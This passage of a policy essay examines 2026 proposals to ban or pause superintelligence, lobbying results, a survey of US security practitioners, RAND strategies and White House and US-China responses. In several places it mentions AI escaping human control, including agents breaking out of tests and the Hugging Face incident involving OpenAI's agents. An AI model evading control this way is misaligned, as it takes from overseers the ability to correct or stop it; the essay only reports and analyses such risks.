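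The other proposals mostly concern who should write the rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing certain new obligations on developers, although one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping stronger state protections. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill and might introduce it within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws. The Stop Rogue AI Act would be the least demanding for companies because its guidelines would be voluntary, as Common Dreams pointed out.

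### The Sanders–Casar ban

On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Twenty days later he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

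Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had clear rules. This would give the president a great deal of control over how long it lasted. A president who opposed the pause could quickly staff the department with people who agreed, while one who supported it could leave some posts empty for years.

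The ban itself would last longer, and it may cover more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition therefore covers artificial general intelligence too. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new Astra model might already qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban could apply to a product already on sale, which would make it much harder to defend as a precaution against something nobody has built.

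People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. The sponsors compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The China objection applies almost fully to this bill, because neither the pause nor the ban would wait for China to agree. The sponsors do want the United States to pursue international agreements and use export controls to keep anyone else from building superintelligence, and the new department would work on this with the State Department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He said that no other industry got to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good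 reason to prefer a law to voluntary commitments, but it does not address what would happen if China kept going.

America would be risking a lead of about three to seven months, according to estimates used by Scher and colleagues, Neo Research and Mahmood. Setting up a cabinet department and writing its rules could easily take longer, so if Chinese companies kept working at the same speed, they could catch up before the pause ended.

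Chinese developers might slow down if American developers paused. The best evidence comes from Mahmood, who was arguing for something else. He thought distillation could explain why Chinese models stay a steady few months behind American ones, since companies that copy tend to follow at a constant distance. If he is right, Chinese developers would catch up with the last American model and then have nothing better to copy. They would still have their own researchers and whatever secrets they had already stolen, so an American pause would probably slow China without stopping it. The sponsors could make this argument to a sceptical Republican, though it would not justify the permanent ban unless China eventually stopped too.

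Casar used the language of American security. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) quotes his statement that superintelligence "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". The sponsors' summary also mentions systems that could overthrow the American government. The bill still did not attract a Republican lead sponsor. It is hard to say what deterred Republicans, because anyone who joined would have to work with Sanders, support a new federal department and let America stop before China.

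Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI developers endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was speaking for himself. They were backing a pause that would bind their own employers before any foreign rival.

The Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse the halt. Steinhauser credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously, but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had already praised the kill-switch bill and asked Trump to make a verifiable deal with Xi, so he shares the sponsors' fear of losing control. As a Republican strategist, he may have many reasons to avoid a progressive bill. Still, if a group like his will not endorse a halt that begins in the United States, members of Congress who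 worry less about AI are unlikely to.

On 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Ro Khanna of California, by then the senior Democrat on the China committee, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". In June 2025 he had asked the committee's witnesses about a similar arrangement for companies, in which outsiders would verify that they met safety standards. A halt would need inspections to answer the China objection, but the sponsors' summary of the ban does not mention them. Khanna, however, wanted inspections to support safety standards, and both countries could keep building more powerful systems under those standards.

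The ban is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and its sponsors seem to be planning beyond this one. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives saw it as a top priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress. Many more voters could hear about a halt in 2028 as a result. But it could also come to look like a Democratic cause, which would make it harder to present as a national security measure.

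### What lobbying has achieved

Andrea Miotti's ControlAI has asked members of Congress for a global prohibition on superintelligence. It says that since mid-2025 it has briefed over 100 members and staff on the risk of extinction and helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. It does not support moratoriums on data centres, such as the one Sanders proposed in March 2026, because it thinks they do not address that risk.

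According to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, published in spring 2026, 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices had been briefed after about nine months of work by the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees. Most of the people briefed were staff, who matter a great deal because they write the bills and often advise members how to vote. But 18 members is about 3% of Congress, and a briefing doesn't commit anyone to anything.

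ControlAI's larger numbers come from Britain. Its lessons from more than 140 briefings come from its work with British lawmakers. By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 British lawmakers had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

The British politicians signed a statement milder than what ControlAI wants from Congress. In it, they warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. They don't ask for a ban or mention China. British politicians also have less reason to raise the China objection, because Britain is not one of the two countries leading the AI race.

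lgonza and the co-author judged this one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British politics. They belong to a group that some ControlAI employees founded, and they disclose this, but it means the assessment is not independent. Much of their data also came from ControlAI. Their comparison flatters the campaign in one respect. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in a year, or about seven a month. ControlAI's 125 signatures include peers and members of devolved legislatures. Only about half of the 93 from Westminster sat in the Commons, which works out at around three a month. The People's Pledge did have a sympathetic press and a public that already agreed with it.

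The assessment measures how quickly politicians signed, so it offers little evidence of what they would have done without a briefing. The clearest result it can trace to the campaign is an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and supporter of ControlAI, drafted with the group's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and closely resembles the American kill-switch bill. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not yet considered it when the assessment was written. Persuading British politicians that superintelligence threatened national security had led, at least at first, to a proposal for a power to switch AI off rather than a ban on building superintelligence.

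Lieu's record suggests that convincing members of the danger may not be the main obstacle in Congress either. When ControlAI began its British campaign in December 2024, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to lgonza and the co-author. He took the danger seriously without needing a briefing, and he still chose to sponsor a kill switch.

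## How security officials and the White House have responded

If Congress passed a halt, generals, diplomats and intelligence officers would have to tell lawmakers whether China was complying, and act if it was not. Their views on the security argument are hard to learn because serving officials rarely criticise policy in public and former ones speak only for themselves.

### What 111 practitioners think of the risk

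The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran a confidential survey. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people who took part between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

IST asked 111 people how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and how large a risk of catastrophe would be worth running for the wealth and power that come from leading in AI. They answered in ranges, such as 1% to under 5%. Only 56 gave a definite answer to both questions, and 61% of those put the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable. About 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine chose the same range for both, and 22 put the risk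 lower.

The 61% is 34 people, fewer than a third of those surveyed. Some of the nine may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit. Even if IST had picked the 56 at random, the margin of error would be about 13 points.

The result also covers more than loss of control, since a terrorist group that used an obedient AI to design a virus would fit the question too. At the launch event, however, which Mauro (2026) describes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili presented the result as the risk of humans losing control of AI and causing a catastrophe. These practitioners feared misuse most. When they ranked the threats AI poses to American security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, against 39% for humans gradually ceding agency to AI.

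IST separately asked respondents how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, even though that question covered a longer period. A majority put the chance of extinction in the next 50 years below 1%.

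Many of these practitioners therefore seem to expect AI to escape human control without killing millions. They may be picturing an agent that breaks out of a test, does some damage and gets caught. In the earlier invented example, America loses 1,000 if AI escapes control, ten times what it gains from victory. If it lost only 100, building superintelligence alone would be worthwhile at any risk below 50%, and the median practitioner's estimate of 33% would be no reason to stop.

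An advocate who warns this audience that AI might escape mostly repeats what it already believes. Showing that officials could not contain the damage afterwards is harder.

The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face incident. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says she is sure that the recent incidents would have influenced the results. She is probably right, but the effect could have gone in either direction, because the Hugging Face incident showed both that AI can get out of control and that people can regain control of it.

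### Who answered, and who might not have

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional contacts and people they suggested, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who already think AI is an important issue are probably over-represented. The Future of Life Institute, which runs the petition for a prohibition, supported the work. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have wanted to sound more thoughtful than they would on a form.

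A bigger limitation for the security argument is that the published figures combine serving officials with former officials and outside experts, so readers cannot tell what people now in government think. An official who has to defend the administration's policy every day may see the risk differently from a retired one who advises a think tank.

The survey is still useful because it reached experienced people whom researchers had struggled to reach before. It is good evidence that some American security professionals are concerned about losing control, though it does not reliably show how common that concern is.

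### Their views on China, agreements and speed

Fifty-four percent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% thought AI would reduce it. Asked whether America should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 61% said yes and 10% said no. Most of the 14 people who answered "other" gave conditional support, and some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such agreements.

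The respondents had less faith in international coordination to prevent an AI catastrophe. It ranked last among the measures IST listed, with 44% rating it effective, while testing and evaluating models ranked first. At least a sixth of them must therefore want arms control without much confidence in coordination. That is a reasonable position for people who have worked on arms control and know how often it fails. It also suggests that these practitioners would want to see inspections work before they cared how advocates described them.

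On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 12% gave strong priority to safety, and 2% to speed.

IST's policy questions did not include a halt as an option. The closest question asked respondents what kinds of AI they wanted developers to prioritise. Only 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which would fit most conceptions of superintelligence. Most of the rest preferred systems that were narrower, less autonomous or both. This is encouraging for a halt that leaves narrow AI alone, but people who would not prioritise a technology do not necessarily want the government to ban it.

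Of the same people, 59% named the slow speed of the government's response as one of the most significant gaps in America's defences against AI threats. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." An official who feels this way may respond to a warning about superintelligence by asking for faster procurement.

### Former officials and the Pentagon

Mike Mullen and Susan Rice are two of the best-known former security officials to support a prohibition. Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Rice was Obama's national security adviser. Both signed the Statement on Superintelligence when the Future of Life Institute published it in October 2025. Their support makes it harder to dismiss a halt as a proposal from people who have never had to think about a hostile power.

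But Mullen's and Rice's signatures do not show how they would answer the China objection. The statement is very short and does not mention China or explain how anyone would enforce the prohibition. The two could have signed it because they thought a verified agreement was possible, or because they thought the danger was great enough to justify asking for one anyway.

In their foreword to the IST survey, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, called the results "not comforting". They advised AI companies to build up the capacity, inside and outside government, to test and verify their systems instead of pouring resources into the capability race, but they did not call for a halt.

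The Pentagon's official position is close to the opposite of the argument for a halt. In its AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It therefore acknowledges that AI systems might not have the goals their makers intended, and accepts that risk for the sake of speed. In June, Trump signed a national security memorandum directing the Pentagon to rewrite its decade-old policy on autonomous weapons and to give soldiers and intelligence analysts the most advanced models sooner.

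Congress also gave the Pentagon an AI Futures Steering Committee in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention it among measures meant to speed up adoption, though judging by its name, it could have become the place where serving officials asked whether America should build superintelligence at all. The committee does not seem to have published any findings yet.

Former officials' public positions range from supporting a prohibition to wanting more testing, while the department that would have to carry out any strikes on a rival's data centres wants to go faster. Some people in the department may disagree privately, but they have not said so under their own names.

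### RAND's plan to keep the options open

Researchers at RAND have proposed a strategy, called "Freedom of Action", that commits America neither to racing nor to halting. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who testified beside Mark Beall in 2025, summarises their paper, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, the researchers want the government to spend money now so that it can choose later.

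Much of that money would pay for measures a halt would need, and a supporter of the race could approve nearly all of them as insurance. The government would learn to track computing power at home and abroad, develop technology to verify possible agreements, and train regulators to understand the most advanced systems. It would also prepare emergency plans, fund safety research and modernise the security agencies.

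RAND compares seven broad strategies, and two of them involve a halt. Under "Moratorium", America would seek a verifiable global stop to AI development above set thresholds. Under "Deterrence", it would stop its own most advanced AI development and use every available means to prevent foreign projects, destroying them if necessary. Deterrence fits the security argument most closely because it does not need China's consent. It goes further than MAIM, which does not require any country to stop first. An American president who adopted it would have to give up the country's lead and then risk a war to stop China from taking it.

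According to RAND, the best strategy depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people can live safely alongside advanced AI, whether countries can agree to restrain themselves, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone could suppress a rival's programme. Someone who thinks danger is close and restraint is possible should favour a moratorium. If danger is close but restraint is not possible, the remaining options are coercion and preparing for the worst.

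Keeping options open is a good plan only if the government can tell when to use them. Suppose that p, the chance of losing control, is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and nobody yet knows which. With the invented payoffs used earlier, a race is worth +31 at 2% and −158 at 20%, or about −64 on average, so a mutual halt worth 0 is better. A government that learned the true figure in time could race at 2% and halt at 20%, which averages about +15, but one that learned it too late would already have raced.

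Waiting is then better than an immediate halt only if the chance of learning in time is above about 80%. On the similar question of whether reliable warning signs would come before AI systems with human-level ability in every field, 39% of IST's practitioners were confident and 39% were sceptical. The 80% threshold is based on a permanent halt, and an immediate halt would look even better if governments could lift it after reassuring evidence.

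RAND would presumably answer that no mutual halt is available today, so the downside of waiting is smaller than the arithmetic implies. That reply is fair for now, but it becomes weaker if the government builds verification tools and never uses them.

Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), is further from a halt. Frelinger and Mueller want America to avoid strategic disaster on the way to human-level AI, however the technology develops. They would make the country's AI systems more resilient and prepare its forces for enemies who use AI, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. Officials alarmed by both a race and a halt may find this the easiest choice, though it would do little to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

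Clark thinks the government's actual strategy is mostly the one RAND calls "Acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to produce safety as a by-product. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. He is not a neutral judge, because his company has been asking for brakes, but the White House's statements in 2026 mostly support his view.

### What the White House accepted and refused

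The Trump administration spent much of 2026 responding to requests to restrain AI, with or without China. Its responses give a rough idea of which arguments it will listen to.

| 2026 | Proposal | Response | Would it limit what American companies build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Keep powerful models away from terrorists and other nonstate actors | Accepted in principle | No |
| 22 September | International control of AI | Rejected | Possibly |
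| 25 September | A dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents | Accepted | No |
| 26 September | Slow AI development down | Rejected | Yes |
| 29 September | Govern AI together with China | Rejected | Possibly |
| November | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Accepted | No |

Trump told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Roytburg reported. Four days later, after Xi Jinping's visit, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, also quotes him on cooperation with Beijing: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

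On 29 September Trump said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He met the heads of the largest AI companies later that day. Afterwards he again rejected both a slowdown and cooperation with China on safety, as Gillund (2026) reported in *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid*.

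He accepted a modest arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that each country notify the other about AI incidents that affect national security. The two sides agreed to a channel for this, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A Chinese or American laboratory that lost control of a model might decide that the incident was too small to report.

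In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement extends one that Joe Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Security officials can easily support this promise. In IST's survey, 96% thought that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% thought AI should not start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states.

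The proposals the administration accepted deal with terrorists, dangerous incidents and military command. These are all security subjects, which seems to favour advocates who talk about security. But none of the proposals would stop an American company from training a more powerful model, and the administration may have accepted them for that reason rather than for their language.

The phrase "human control" gives some idea of which explanation is better. Standing beside Trump on 24 September, Xi said the two countries should keep AI development "always under human control". Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Two months later Trump agreed, in wording close to Xi's, to human control of military decisions, but the agreement placed no limits on developers.

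Trump's response to the word "guardrails" also changed. In May, he used it approvingly about his talks in Beijing, when the main subject was terrorists. By September, people were using it to mean rules for companies, and he answered, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown but took the China objection seriously, warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland, saying that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also suggested that winning would help with the risks.

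Trump's reply shows that mentioning the Chinese threat was not enough to win him over. It does not prove that he would refuse a mutual halt with inspections, because he was answering Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

### The lead and the "hoax"

The two main reasons Trump has given for refusing to slow down are that America is far ahead and that the danger is not real. Advocates of a halt often concentrate on the first, arguing that a lead is worthless if nobody can control the resulting AI, but the second may matter more.

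In the invented example, America wins 70% of races, and a race is worse than a mutual halt once p exceeds about 4.9%. If Trump is right about the lead and America wins 90% of the time, the threshold rises only to about 7.7%. Even if America were certain to win, it would rise only to 9.1%. A president who accepted the practitioners' median estimate of 33% for p, and thought losing control would be as disastrous as the example assumes, would therefore still want a halt. A president who believed, as Trump said in Ireland, that people are "bringing up things that won't happen" would race even with a much smaller lead than Trump claims to have.

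This is a particular problem for the security argument, whose central claim is that uncontrolled AI threatens Americans. Trump has repeatedly called that claim a hoax, comparing it to global warming and the investigation into Russia's role in his 2016 campaign. Describing a halt as protection does not help if the listener denies the threat. He does accept that AI would be dangerous in the hands of terrorists, perhaps because he already saw terrorists as a threat.

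Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, went a little further than Trump, saying on 13 September that AI needed some safety measures so that it "doesn't run away". He added that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Two weeks later, before joining the White House meeting with the companies, he said that "we do not need a moratorium" because it would make the country lose the race.

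Neither man was following public opinion very closely. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September found that 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development. Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's. Trump claimed in his post of 24 September that China also wanted to leave AI alone. Xi's remarks were more cautious, although he did not propose a halt either.

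### Banning "superintelligence" in a government that uses "Super Intelligence"

Trump's post that morning also shows how confusing the administration's new vocabulary can be. He wrote that "super intelligence" would be a big topic at the summit, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", by which he meant that he did not want new rules for AI. If the term had its older meaning, leaving it where it is would mean not building it, and Trump would have endorsed a halt.

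The confusion probably makes a ban harder to explain, because voters may think it would ban chatbots. An opponent could encourage that mistake without saying anything false, since the government's term covers chatbots. The two terms sound identical, so capitalization can't distinguish them when an advocate speaks on the radio.

The same problem could affect diplomacy. China has agreed to use the American term, and the two countries have named their new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue. An American official who wanted to use the forum to discuss superintelligence in the older sense would first have to find another name for the subject.

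The White House may have helped advocates of a halt by telling Americans that the country is racing to "Super Intelligence". This has made an obscure idea familiar, and the name may lead some people to ask whether anyone can control the technology. No pollster appears to have tested whether the rebrand makes people more worried or more confused.

Advocates can avoid most of the difficulty by describing the system they mean, as the AI Policy Institute did when it asked voters about "smarter-than-human" AI. Legislation would also need a definition, because a court could not enforce a ban that relied on a word federal agencies now apply to film recommenders.

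### The case against negotiating

Many hawks in Washington think Trump has been too willing to negotiate with Xi. In *Winning the Competition, Not the Negotiation*, an essay for the Ronald Reagan Institute about the Beijing summit in May, Sobolik argues that Trump believes in a deal that benefits both countries while Xi is trying to win a new cold war. If Trump keeps looking for such a deal, Sobolik writes, he will give Beijing "the one thing it needs more than capital and technology: time".

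Sobolik is writing mainly about trade. He does not discuss a halt or object to talks about AI safety as such, and his advice on AI is to stop selling advanced chips to China and to tighten controls on the machines that make them. But his argument is easy to apply to a halt. He says China's government is famous for delay and prevarication. It could agree to a halt, argue about the inspections for years, and meanwhile build the chip industry it lacks. He reports that Huawei may need until the end of 2027 to make anything comparable to the chips America has been selling. A halt might have to last for decades, so America's advantage in chips could disappear long before it ended.

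He also wants to remove hidden "kill switches" from American infrastructure, including data centres, because he fears Beijing could use them in a crisis. He is therefore unlikely to welcome an agreement that lets Chinese officials inspect American data centres, let alone turn the computers off.

China's behaviour in September gives this view some support. Roytburg reported that Xi's main requests during his visit included looser American chip controls. China has also set up its own international AI organisation, whose 29 member countries include no major Western democracy. A hawk can reasonably suspect that Chinese leaders talk about safety partly because it helps them get chips and allies.

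The extended objection is strongest against an agreement that binds America at once and China later. It is weaker against the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would put inspectors in chip factories and ban research on better AI chips, so that neither country could use the time to catch up. The remaining danger is that the agreement might collapse after China had learned more about American data centres. If America's advantage is temporary, as some hawks think, and its bargaining position will only get worse, it has a reason to seek strict terms now, though Sobolik would rather use the leverage to win.

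People who favour narrow talks reply that discussing specific dangers does not require America to slow down, so it gives China no extra time. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work on AI and national security, said at the launch of the IST survey that it was "very important that we start talking to the Chinese in detail". He listed biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, nuclear command and biodefence as topics. His institute wants superintelligence prohibited, but he did not ask for that to be on the agenda.

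Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News why the agenda might have to stay short. She said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. Analysts told CBS News that September's agreements mattered even without a major breakthrough, because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

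Amodei wants the small agreements to lead to larger ones. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to check one another's promises, and later a global system for raising the alarm. Inspectors who learn to verify a minor agreement might later be able to verify a major one. But a government can promise not to help terrorists make a virus without revealing how many chips it owns, so the early agreements could succeed for years without producing the inspections a halt would need.
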